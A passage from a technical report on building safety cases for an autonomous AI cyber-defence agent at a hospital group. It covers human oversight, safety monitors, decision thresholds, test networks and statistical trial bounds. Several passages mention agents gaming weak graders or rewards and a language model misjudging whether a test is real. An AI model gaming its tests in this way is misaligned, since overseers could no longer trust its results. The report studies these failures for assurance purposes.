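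Some of Adelard's structure still applies without a human operator. For example, whether a requirement is well-defined does not depend on whether an operator is present. Removing the operator weakens the argument about controls the most.

Controls can remove the cause of a hazard or contain the hazard through the system's design or operating procedures. Bloomfield and colleagues expect operating procedures to be harder to use when no operator is present. They suggest remote monitoring as a partial substitute, though it needs trained staff and may not work in every situation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* describes the same difficulty more generally. Engineers have usually built partial automation around human oversight as a central safeguard, so handing the task over to AI undermines standards that depend on that oversight.

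In Adelard's list of defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues offer four responses if nobody can find a practicable design control for the machine-learning part: add a safety monitor, add operator controls, limit the deployment, or consider not deploying the system. If nobody can find a practicable operator control, only the last two are left. A safety case for Level 4 can't rely on real-time operator controls, so its design controls have to be very good.

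The level of autonomy also changes which risks are judged tolerable. The templates separate people involved with the system, who can be trained, from everyone else, and the two groups face different risks. Analysts are clearly involved at Level 2, but at Level 4 it is unclear who counts as involved, and most of the people a mistake could affect are nurses, doctors and patients who have no part in running the agent.

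Kott is less worried about losing live supervision. He compares a person who interrupts a defence agent to the passenger of a self-driving car who grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger is out of practice and will probably do worse than the car. Kott thinks a person is even less likely to do better in cyber defence, where events are faster and there is more information to process. He wants people to shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training data and test cases, and to adjust its goals and limits while it runs without interrupting individual decisions. In Adelard's terms, he wants to replace operating procedures with design controls. His argument is persuasive for actions that must happen within seconds, but it is weak for wiping a machine, because the hospital can isolate the machine first and give an analyst an hour to decide what to do next.

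The templates assume "limited tension between operational needs and safety", which does not hold for a defence agent at any Level. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone with only passive defences, such as armour plating. Their safety monitor is a simpler component that watches the surroundings, the state of the machine-learning part and its behaviour, and starts a recovery action, such as slowing down or halting, when something leaves the permitted range. Halting is usually safe for a vehicle, but if a defence agent halts, the intruder is free to continue. The hospital's monitor therefore needs to be able to hand the work over, for instance to the old playbooks and an analyst on call, and the safety case has to cover that arrangement as well.

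### Why defensive actions are risky

Defenders have more trouble than attackers in telling whether an action worked. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an explanation that Dave Chismon of the NCSC gave in September 2026. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when the exploit works or the malware "calls home", and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no clear success state. If an agent isolates a computer and nothing further happens, it may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

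Failure also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a defender acts on the live systems it is trying to protect and can damage them. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to connect from outside and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He writes that some board members would see a botched defence that takes down the company's systems as much the same as an attack that does so. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

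Kott, who had already examined the problem in *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021), attributes the risk to the agent's complex architecture, in which much can go wrong, and to its purpose, which is to make changes. He likens the agent to a robot that has to carry a chain saw. He would confine destructive actions to the computer the agent runs on. The hospital agent works through tools that reach all 4,000 devices, so the group cannot rely on that limit.

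Even a correct defensive change can do harm if it comes too fast. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in an August 2026 letter that faster software patching could itself cause operational problems if firms' processes for change, testing and recovery do not adapt safely (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

### The harms, action by action

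The author must now list the harms the agent could do to this hospital group. Bloomfield and colleagues would have end users help with the list, alongside specialists in safety and machine learning. An end user such as the pharmacist may be the only person who knows that the label printer runs from an office desktop.

| Action | Services stopped | Users locked out | Evidence destroyed | Other people's networks |
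|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Heavy searches may slow a busy server | None | None | Private data may reach the model's supplier |
| Block an outside address | Laboratory results stop arriving | Staff who connect from that address | Later traffic that would have shown what the intruder wanted | Innocent organisations that share the address |
| Isolate an office computer | Anything that secretly depends on it | Its user | Little, if the machine stays switched on | Usually none |
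| Disable an account | Software that logs in with it | A doctor in the middle of a shift | Little | Partner systems that accept the same login |
| Isolate a clinical server | Records or scans for a whole site | Everyone who uses them | Little, if the machine stays switched on | GPs and neighbouring hospitals that read from it |
| Wipe a machine | Whatever it ran, until staff rebuild it | Its users | Traces of how the intruder got in | Clues that would have helped other victims |

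The evidence column is easy to overlook because the damage appears later. Suppose an intruder really has taken over a computer in the outpatient department and, on the agent's advice, a technician wipes it before anyone copies the disk. The attack stops, but the group cannot find out which patients' records the intruder copied or how the intruder got in, so the same route may still be open. By the group's definition, wiping the computer is a serious wrong action because isolating it would have stopped the attack and nobody can restore the erased evidence.

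An agent can also harm outsiders. Many websites can share one internet address at a hosting company, so blocking an attacker's address may also cut the hospital off from a blameless supplier. The supplier did not choose the agent and has no analyst watching it. Who may lawfully approve such a risk on the supplier's behalf is a separate question.

Chismon's post also offers a framework for judging how risky an action is to automate, by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability matters most for blocking an address, because nobody at the hospital knows in advance who else uses it. A block can therefore do harm even though an analyst can undo it in minutes. Reach matters most for isolation, because the agent can repeat a small mistake across hundreds of machines.

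Bloomfield and colleagues accept that, for all but trivial systems, no list of harms is certain to be complete. They look instead for reasonable signs of thoroughness, such as reviews by the right people, simulations and reports of past incidents. The past incident most worth studying did not involve an attacker.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. The update required a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In England the failure affected an appointment and records system, and the NHS reported disruption at most GP practices.

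CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not restore the machines that had already crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

The failure shows how far one mistake can spread when a defensive tool has deep access to many computers and changes them all at once. It also shows that recovering from a bad instruction can take much longer than withdrawing it. The "minutes" in the hospital's list of actions hold only if the affected machines still respond to commands. The failure gives no estimate of how often an agent will choose badly, because no defence agent was involved and the update was not a response to an attack.

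The failure exposes a second gap in the main claim. The hospital group would count CrowdStrike's update as one wrong action, so a year with one such event would meet the target. The claim therefore needs to limit the size of errors as well as their frequency. The group might require that no single error, however often the agent repeats it, can disconnect more than twenty office computers or one clinical server before a person checks it. The same limit needs to apply to the agent's own updates, because a faulty update could reach every device the agent controls.

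### Waiting also does harm

Limiting what an agent does can also cause harm. *From Promise to Peril (2025)*, a study of language models in cyber security, lists too little reliance on automation as a risk, since overloaded analysts may miss serious events or respond too slowly. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the NCSC's fear that attackers moving at machine speed will leave fewer opportunities to respond. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) covers defensive guidance that CISA, the American cyber security agency, issued in December 2026.

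The NCSC thus holds that attackers are getting faster and that agentic defence is not yet ready to rely on. Chismon tells organisations not to wait for agents to protect them and to keep improving their security "the traditional way". The incidents the NCSC described in November 2026 support this advice, because the attackers' agents exploited no new kinds of weakness. Whitehouse quotes that description in a later issue of his newsletter. A hospital that fixes familiar weaknesses will less often have to choose between a hasty action and a slow one.

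Some such moments will remain, and the choice then depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way. Let C be the cost of a wrong action, meaning one taken when there is no attack, and let L be the extra loss if there is an attack and the agent waits for a person. If the agent acts at once, it wastes C whenever there is no attack, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the expected cost is p × L. Acting at once is cheaper when

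(1 − p) × C < p × L

and rearranging this gives

p > C / (C + L)

The harm an action causes when the attack is real is left out, because an analyst would have to take the same action later anyway.

For an office computer, let C be £500, roughly the price of a lost day's work and a technician's visit. L is £49,500, because an intruder left alone may spread to other machines. The threshold is 500 / 50,000, or 1%. For a clinical server, C is £200,000 and L is £300,000, so the threshold is 200,000 / 500,000, or 40%. The agent needs far stronger evidence before it acts on the server, even though waiting costs more there, because acting by mistake is so expensive.

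The same alert can therefore justify one action and not the other. Suppose an intruder has taken over 2 of the group's 4,000 devices, and an alert goes off on 90% of compromised devices and 1% of healthy ones. This gives, on average, 1.8 true alerts and about 40 false ones, so each alert has about a 4% chance of being real. That is high enough to justify isolating an office computer but far too low to justify isolating a clinical server. If all the alerts came from office computers, isolating every one would waste about £20,000 on healthy machines and save about £89,000 on the two under attack. Most of an agent's low-cost actions will therefore look wrong even when it follows the rule correctly.

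### Where the rule breaks down

Each further isolation can cost more than the last, because isolating forty office computers may leave a department with none. If C rises to £5,000, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, and the 4% alert no longer justifies acting. The agent needs to take account of the computers it has already disconnected.

L depends on how quickly analysts respond as well as on the attacker. If an analyst reliably answers within five minutes, waiting costs less. If that cut L for the server from £300,000 to £50,000, the threshold would rise from 40% to 80%. The case for letting the agent act alone is then weaker by day than at night, and hiring another night analyst would weaken the case at night too.

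The derivation also assumes that the action prevents all of the extra loss. If isolating the server would prevent only half of it, because the intruder has already reached other machines, L effectively falls to £150,000 and the threshold rises to 57%.

Putting a price on C is awkward in a hospital, because no sum of money for a missing scan captures the chance that a patient dies without it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe risk tables that rank accidents by injuries and deaths. The group can use the rule for ordinary costs and still forbid certain actions outright, such as isolating an operating theatre's server during surgery.

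The least reliable number is usually p, the probability that the attack is real. Suppose the agent puts p at 70% for an attack on a clinical server. Under the rule, acting at once has an expected cost of £60,000, against £210,000 for waiting, so keeping the action at Level 2 seems too expensive. But if attacks turn out to be real in only 30% of the cases where the agent reports 70%, the expected cost is £140,000 for acting and £90,000 for waiting, so it is better to wait for the analyst. Before the group lets the agent apply the rule to servers by itself, the safety case needs evidence that the agent's stated probabilities match how often attacks are real.

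Even if the agent's probabilities are accurate, the rule can conflict with the main claim. If the agent isolates clinical servers whenever it is 70% sure of an attack, and it is right 70% of the time, three in every ten isolations will stop an essential service unnecessarily. A limit of one serious wrong action a year would therefore allow only about three such isolations a year, even though each had the lower expected loss on the evidence available. The group can require more certainty before the agent isolates a server and accept larger losses when attacks are real, or it can allow more than one serious wrong action a year and explain to its patients why.

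## Gathering evidence from test networks

The hospital group claims that its agent will take at most one serious wrong action a year, and its rule for when to act works only if the agent's stated probabilities are accurate. The group needs evidence for both, but it cannot give an untested agent control of a working hospital's network to get it. Testing therefore starts on networks where a mistake does no harm and moves in steps towards the hospital's own.

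### Four steps towards the live network

A simulation is a program that keeps a list of imaginary computers and calculates what each action does to them. When the agent isolates a ward computer, the program changes one entry from "connected" to "isolated". An emulation runs real operating systems and security tools on virtual machines, so the same command runs through a real tool and may fail or take a minute. A copy of the live network also reproduces the group's own accounts, settings and connections, but uses invented patient records. In shadow running, the agent receives live data and decides what to do, but its decisions are not carried out.

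| Test | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing except the rules somebody wrote | Gross errors, over millions of cheap runs | Anything its authors left out |
| Emulation | Operating systems and security tools | Commands that fail, arrive late or have side effects | The group's own odd arrangements |
| Copy of the live network | The group's settings and known connections as well | Services that stop when one machine goes | Connections nobody recorded, and the staff |
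| Shadow running | Live data, staff and any attackers | How often the agent is wrong on ordinary days | What its actions would have caused |

Simulation is by far the fastest option. In *AI vs. AI*, Miles describes CAESAR, a simulator and an emulator built as a matching pair. Training agents in the simulator and then moving them to the emulator was more than a thousand times faster than training them in a real system. A week of practice in the simulator would take about 19 years in a real system, so reinforcement learning is hardly possible without a simulator. The hospital group's agent uses a language model, which needs no such practice, so the group can spend most of its money on the later steps.

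A good result at one step may not hold at the next. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a test environment and the real system.

### The British military trials

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) moved agents from the first step to the second. Dstl funded it for four years, until March 2025, to develop agents that could defend military platforms and networks. Frazer-Nash led the companies that built the agents, and QinetiQ led a separate track that provided the test environments and evaluated the agents. This separation matters because developers have an interest in their own agents scoring well.

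The separation was incomplete because the evaluation results went back to the developers to help them improve the agents' performance, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*. This was sensible, but developers who tune an agent after each evaluation may end up with one that does better on the evaluator's scenarios than on new ones. The hospital group should keep some scenarios hidden from the vendor and use them only once, at the end.

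QinetiQ followed a six-phase process, though its public account does not name the phases. Evaluators repeatedly identify the main risks, estimate and report them, and update the estimates as evidence comes in. Three firms (Applied Data Science Partners, BMT and Frazer-Nash) trained the agents in a simulator called PrimAITE. According to QinetiQ, PrimAITE represents connections, ports, traffic, operating systems and services, and runs quickly enough for fast training. The best agent then moved to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment that runs on virtual machines. Both environments modelled a military communications network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives.

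The evaluators measured success by whether the mission could continue. This is a better measure than the number of computers the attacker holds, because an agent could reduce that number to zero by disconnecting everything. A hospital, for example, could measure the share of urgent tasks, such as fetching a scan, that staff complete on time.

QinetiQ compared the network's performance with no attack and no agent, under attack, and after the agent had tried to recover it. It also ran the agent with no attack under way, to see what harm the agent did by itself. An invented example shows why a hospital needs this last check. Suppose staff complete 98% of urgent tasks on time on a normal day without the agent and 93% with it. During an attack, they complete 60% without the agent and 90% with it. The agent therefore adds thirty points on a day with an attack and takes away five on a day without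 one, so it raises the average completion rate only if the hospital is under attack more than one day in seven.

QinetiQ's April 2025 account gives no scores, but it reports that the move to PalisAIDE exposed gaps in how the two environments were configured, and that more varied training could make agents more robust. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) cites an account of the same move that reports some success after significant engineering effort. A hospital can therefore copy the method, but it has no error rate from ARCD to use in its own safety case.

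Other ARCD teams connected agents to more realistic equipment. According to Frazer-Nash, they put one agent on a drone system and another on Dstl's stand-in for the system that controls a Royal Navy ship's machinery. The first drone trials showed that the agent could be integrated with the equipment. Integration is necessary, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would choose the wrong action.

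### What happened to agents trained on CAGE

Most academic work has stayed in simulators. The best known come from the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges, which give researchers a shared network to defend. CAGE 2, the challenge researchers use most, has a network of 13 computers in three groups: ordinary users, enterprise servers, and operations, which contains a critical server. The defender has to keep the attacker away from that server. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for it, while another, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way.

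In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained defence agents on a lightweight version of CAGE 2 and then changed the attacker. In the table below, the best possible score is zero, and lower scores are worse.

| Agent trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
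| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The agent trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as it did against B-line. A vendor who tested it only against B-line could truthfully report a score of −19.0, and the buyer would have no warning of the larger loss against Meander.

McFadden and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that training against both attackers helps. Against a mixture of attackers, the agent trained against both scored −60.2 and the agent trained only against B-line scored −61.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The worst score of the agent trained against both, −79.2, was also about the same as that of the agent trained only against Meander. Varied training made the agent less dependent on meeting a familiar attacker, but it did worse against each attacker than the agent trained only against that one.

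Even the order of play made a large difference. In the original game, the defender moves first in each turn. Agents trained this way lost 17.2 points when tested in the same order and 72.7 when the attacker moved first. Real attackers do not take turns, so neither figure tells us much about how the agents would perform on a hospital's network.

Hicks and colleagues list two later projects that criticised CAGE 2 itself. The developers of CybORG++ found and fixed problems in the original code. The developers of Cyberwheel tried to extend CAGE 2, and their complaints included a network layout that was hard to change, inadequate attackers and the lack of an emulator. A safety case that cites a CAGE 2 score should therefore state which version produced it.

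Testing an agent on a new network is separate from testing it against a new attacker. Miles reports an experiment that used GPT-4 to generate 80 training networks, averaging 24 computers each. Agents trained on more networks did better on networks they had never seen. The hospital group has 4,000 devices, so its network differs from the training networks in size as well as layout.

A tester can also search for the attacker that a particular agent handles worst. Miles describes how BAE Systems did this for a CAGE 2 agent by measuring how much an attacker gained from switching to the methods that worked best against the agent. The gain was 39.52 points at first. After BAE trained a combination of agents against successive generations of attackers, the gain was −12.50, which means the search no longer found a better method. A different search might still find one, but this result is much stronger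 evidence than a score against one fixed script.

### Common faults in published results

The CAGE experiments were part of a wider review in which McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cyber security. The papers were published between 2018 and 2025 and either appeared in leading venues or were heavily cited. The reviewers looked for eleven faults and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8 per paper.

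| Fault | Present at least in part | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration that the agent had settled on a stable strategy before training ended | 71% | 42% |
| Missing details of the training settings | 68% | 32% |
| No analysis of how results vary between training runs | 67% | 58% |
| No remedy for the agent seeing only part of the system | 61% | 30% |
| Unclear definition of the task | 59% | 6% |
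| No allowance for changing attackers or networks | 55% | 35% |
| Credit to learning for gains that may come from the environment's design | 50% | 23% |
| Weak reasons for preferring reinforcement learning to other methods | 44% | 12% |
| Oversimplified environment | 41% | 18% |
| Incorrect model of the security task | 35% | 26% |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in practice | 29% | 15% |

Only 7 of the 66 papers were about autonomous cyber defence. The rest covered subjects such as malware and intrusion detection, so the percentages describe the wider field. Two reviewers judged each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt, so the faults may be more common than the table shows.

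Reinforcement learning involves chance, so two agents with the same design and settings can turn out differently, and a single reported training run may be a lucky one. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs and preferably 20 or 50. An organisation buying an agent, however, will install one particular trained agent, so it needs test results for that agent, and new ones whenever the vendor retrains it.

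An oversimplified test environment can hide a serious weakness. In one experiment, an agent that looks for flaws in websites found 88.5% of them when the sites did not sanitise user input, but 41.1% when they did, as a careful developer would ensure.

Another experiment compared agents trained to disguise malware with one that chose its actions at random. The random agent did well, so much of the trained agents' apparent skill came from the actions available to them. The hospital group can guard against overestimating its own agent's skill by running its existing playbooks through the same scenarios. If the playbooks stop nearly as many attacks as the agent, the scenarios are too easy or the agent is unnecessary.

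Switching to a language model removes the faults that concern training runs but leaves most of the others. McFadden and colleagues cite an earlier review of 72 papers on language models in security, which found that every paper had at least one of nine faults.

### Building a better test network

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and governments met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good environment for training and testing defence agents. Hicks and colleagues wrote up their advice and divided the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the imitation network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from how the environment presents the network to the agent: what the agent can see, what it can do, how time passes and what earns a reward.

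The advice about users is the most relevant to a safety case. If the test network has no ordinary users, an agent may learn to defend it in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic, and no score will show this. The hospital group's test network therefore needs simulated nurses who log in at shift changes, suppliers who connect at odd hours and a doctor who enters the wrong password four times in a row. Users like these cause the false alarms on which an agent is likely to make its serious mistakes.

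Simulators can also give an agent information that a real network cannot, such as a list of the computers the attacker controls. The workshop's participants called such information "magic" observations. In the hospital group's earlier example, only about 4% of alerts were real, and an agent that practised with a perfect list would have had no experience of the false alarms that made up the rest. Cyberwheel avoids this problem by building what the agent sees from the output of existing detection tools.

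In many simulators each action takes one turn, but reinstalling a real computer takes much longer than blocking an address, and the attacker carries on in the meantime. Hicks and colleagues recommend that simulated actions take different lengths of time, overlap and sometimes fail.

They also warn against judging an agent by its average reward. A typical scheme might deduct two points for each compromised computer and one for each computer the agent restores. The penalty for restoring a receptionist's laptop is then the same as for restoring the patient records server. ARCD's developers encountered a related problem, and according to Frazer-Nash, one team built a tool that could identify agents whose average reward rose during training although they were not learning to complete their task. Testers should instead record which computers the attacker reached, which services stopped and for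 how long.

Opinions differ on how much detail a test network needs. Hicks and colleagues favour real software wherever possible and want developers to check simple simulators against realistic ones. In *From Abstraction to Reality*, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) argue that methods relying on highly detailed simulations struggle to adapt broadly. They describe a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, that aims to transfer skills from imprecise and abstract models. The two views are compatible for a hospital. The group should reproduce in detail the connections that keep essential services running, because a mistake there causes the harm that the main claim limits. It can represent the rest more roughly and vary it from one test to the next.

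### Tests of language-model agents

ARCD also tested an agent built on GPT-4 without task-specific training. Frazer-Nash reports that it won 90% of its runs in a simulator of a ship's control system and 100% in PrimAITE. It maintained its performance when the testers slightly altered the environment, as long as its existing knowledge was still relevant. GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model would probably need harder tests. These results would not support the hospital group's main claim, because a win rate does not measure how many services the agent interrupted.

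Later tests have looked at repairing software, which differs from removing an intruder but also requires testers to define success. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a 2026 study by the security company 1Password. On complex flaws, the AI systems produced a complete repair that left the software's behaviour intact only 26.0% of the time. In 53.9% of cases, they left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

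The security firm Trail of Bits disputed the study's design. It found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong repair or not to test, and that the study had not used the models' highest reasoning setting. By its count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack that the study supplied. The two percentages measure different things, because a patch can block one attack and leave the underlying flaw open to another. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same weakness in patching benchmarks, where a tool can stop a crash without fixing the bug and the scores often don't reflect the difference.

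A defence agent can pass a weak test without fully removing the intruder. For example, if the test counts an incident as over when the alerts stop, an agent can pass by isolating one infected computer while the intruder still holds a stolen password. The grader should check directly whether the intruder still has access and whether every essential service is running.

A test network must also include enough of the context that the agent would use in a real one. Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks*, reports that an AI agent changed the grade of 75% of 9,967 high-severity findings, and that about half its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource. The 75% only measures how often the agent disagreed with the original grades, so it doesn't show how often the agent was right. To test an agent that works this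 way, the network needs to include door records, staff rotas and neighbouring machines.

Surveys are a poor substitute for trials on test networks. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) covers a poll by the training company SANS Institute, in which 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Active use of AI rose from 50% to 78% over the year, so more people could have seen it fail. The poll counts people who noticed problems, but a safety case needs the number of wrong actions per thousand decisions.

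### Shadow running

Shadow running can supply that number for the group's own network. The agent receives the same alerts as the analysts and can read the same logs, but its accounts cannot change anything. It records each decision, its reasons and its estimate of the probability of an attack. The analysts do not see these records, because they might follow the agent's suggestions, which would make it look better than it is.

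At 60 response decisions a day, four months would produce about 7,200. If the agent and the analysts agreed on 95% of them, investigators would have 360 disagreements to settle, or three a day, preferably without knowing which choice was the agent's. Investigators should also examine a random sample of the agreed decisions, because the agent and the analysts may both make the same mistake, such as trusting a faulty inventory.

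Investigators can also use the records to check the agent's stated probabilities. For example, they can take all the cases in which the agent put the chance of an attack at about 70% and count how many were real attacks.

Shadow running can't show the consequences of the agent's decisions, because the decisions are not carried out. Suppose the agent decides to isolate an office desktop that also runs the pharmacy's label printer. The printer keeps working, so an investigator who doesn't know the desktop runs it will record the decision as a harmless mistake. The group can look for such cases by disconnecting a sample of machines at quiet times, with staff standing by, and seeing what stops working.

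The same limitation makes it hard to test more than one step at a time. After deciding to isolate a computer, the agent would normally check that the connection had closed and choose its next action based on the result. In shadow running, the connection is still open. The testers can end the exercise at that point, which tests only first decisions, or give the agent a made-up result, which makes the rest of the exercise a simulation.

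Real attacks may also be too rare to test the agent's defence, so the group can hire people to attack its network under agreed limits while the agent monitors it. ARCD arranged its first exercise with human attackers only near the end of the programme, according to Frazer-Nash.

### How the tests grow from Level 2 to Level 4

At Level 2, a person reviews each action before the agent takes it, so testing the agent's first decisions covers much of the relevant behaviour. At Levels 3 and 4, the agent's early actions change the network it acts on later, so tests have to cover whole incidents.

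The possibilities multiply quickly. As a rough example, suppose the testers define 40 starting situations by placing eight kinds of incident, one of them a false alarm, in each of five parts of the network. The agent has five response actions, all at the same Level for this comparison.

- At Level 2, with a check before each action, there are 40 × 5 = 200 combinations of situation and action.
- At Level 3, if three actions take effect before an analyst steps in, each situation has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sequences, which makes 5,000.
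- At Level 4, if the agent takes ten actions before the morning review, each situation has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences. The total is about 390 million.

Most of these sequences would never occur, but the testers can't be sure which ones to leave out. The Level 4 figure is also too low, because an agent that chooses its own methods can combine its tools in ways that aren't on any menu.

Tests have to be repeated, which adds to the work. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that an agent can follow different paths from the same starting state, so one successful run shows only that success is possible. The number of runs needed is a statistical question. They also note that an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, its software and the work around it change. Of the 262 papers they mapped, 105 were mainly about how agents behave and only 14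 about whether test results remain valid over time. Level 4 depends most on evidence that results remain valid. A language model may also misjudge whether a test is real, and the safety case has to address that separately.

The group can reduce the number of sequences by restricting the agent. If a Level 4 agent cannot isolate clinical servers or wipe machines, it has three response actions left, and the number of sequences falls from 390 million to about 2.4 million. That is still too many to test one by one, but none of them includes the two most damaging actions.

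## Working out how much the trial data prove

Suppose investigators find no serious wrong action among the 7,200 decisions the agent made during the hospital group's four months of shadow running. This could be because the agent is very good or because it was lucky. A short calculation gives the highest error rate still plausible after such a result, and the group can use that to work out how long the trial needs to be.

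### The bound for an error-free trial

Let p be the probability that any one decision is a serious wrong action, and assume that decisions are independent. The chance that n decisions in a row include no serious wrong action is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, an agent has about a 5% chance of completing a trial of 3,000 decisions without a serious wrong action.

To find the error rate that gives a 5% chance of passing a trial of any length, set

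(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

After n error-free decisions, the group can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. For 7,200 decisions the bound is 1 in 2,400, which corresponds to at most about nine serious wrong actions a year.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence" here means that software worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the group believed before the trial.

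A lower confidence level needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents trained by reinforcement learning. For a simulated walking robot, about 45 error-free episodes are enough to claim a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

### How long the hospital's trial has to be

If nobody intervenes, showing that the agent meets the target of one serious wrong action a year, or one in 21,900 decisions, requires 3 × 21,900 = 65,700 error-free decisions. At 60 decisions a day, that would take three years.

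The trial can be shorter if analysts stop some of the agent's errors, because the agent can then have a higher error rate, which takes less time to check. For example, if analysts stop 90% of its serious wrong actions, the agent can propose ten a year and still meet a target of one.

| Catch rate | Serious wrong actions the agent may propose in a year | Error-free decisions needed | Length of trial |
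|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Level 4) | 1 | 65,700 | 3 years |
| 50% | 2 | 32,850 | About 18 months |
| 8 in 9 | 9 | 7,300 | About 4 months |
| 90% | 10 | 6,570 | About 110 days |

The catch rate is an input to this table. Shadow running shows what the agent would have done, but not how many of its mistakes an analyst would have stopped, so the group needs separate evidence for the catch rate. If the group assumes 90% and the real figure is 50%, a clean 110-day trial is consistent with up to five serious wrong actions a year instead of one.

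The length of the trial does not depend on how many decisions the agent makes a day. An agent that makes 600 decisions a day collects evidence ten times faster than one that makes 60, but it also has ten times as many chances to go wrong each year, so its error rate per decision must be ten times lower. If the target is one missed error a year, the trial takes three years multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. A vendor who advertises "a million decisions without a serious error" should therefore also say how many decisions the agent will make in a year.

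These are the shortest possible trials, because they assume that the agent makes no serious errors. One error in the Level 4 trial would raise the requirement from 65,700 decisions to about 104,000, which would take nearly five years. In the five-line case for the single hospital, the agent made three errors in four months. That is an average of nine a year, but the 95% upper limit is about 23 a year. Even if the analysts stopped eight in nine of those, two or three a year would get through, so the evidence in that case was too weak for its claim.

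Even a good agent may make a serious error during the trial. If its true rate is one every ten years, which is ten times better than the Level 4 target, it still has about a 26% chance of making one in a three-year trial. The group should decide in advance what it will do if that happens, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain the error away.

### Errors that come in runs

The bound assumes that each decision is an independent test, but decisions within one incident are closely linked. If the agent mistakes a backup job for data theft, that one error may lead it to isolate the server, disable the backup account and block the storage supplier.

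Salako and Zhao model this with two parameters: the overall error rate and the chance that one error directly follows another. The table below applies the model to the 110-day trial, for an agent that proposes ten serious wrong actions a year and so just reaches the limit.

| Chance that an error follows an error | Average run of errors | Chance that the agent passes the trial | Error-free decisions needed for 95% confidence |
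|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than usual | 1 | 5% | 6,570 |
| 50% | 2 | 22% | 13,140 |
| 90% | 10 | 74% | 65,700 |

In the last row, the agent makes as many errors a year as in the first, but they all tend to happen on one night, which a 110-day trial will probably miss.

The same problem affects published tests of language-model agents. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company. There was one rule the agent never broke. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of breaking it would be 0.66%. But the runs consisted of 114 tasks, each repeated four times, and counting only the tasks gives a bound of 2.6%. *AgentS4D* (2026) has 328 test cases built from 76 tasks, and likewise calculates its margins of error from the tasks.

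The hospital group can count incidents instead of decisions. If its 60 daily decisions come from 12 incidents, the 110-day trial contains 1,314 incidents, and the upper bound is ten bad incidents a year. Each bad incident might contain five serious wrong actions, so a claim that counts every action separately would have to allow for fifty a year.

Separate incidents can share a cause. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that makes a series of mistakes after driving conditions suddenly change. In a hospital, the change might be a weekend when a department moves to another building and the inventory is wrong for all the department's computers.

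Salako and Zhao let the assessor state how much she doubts that the errors are independent. Their method then finds the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with her stated beliefs and the clean test results. They tried it on a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make such assessments extremely optimistic. Their approach suits a safety case well because it lets reviewers challenge an assumption they might otherwise never notice.

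### Attackers who respond to the agent

Test results predict future performance only if the test cases resemble future use. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this a condition of any forecast based on testing, and adds that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. This condition is harder to meet for a defence agent, because some of its inputs come from people who want it to fail.

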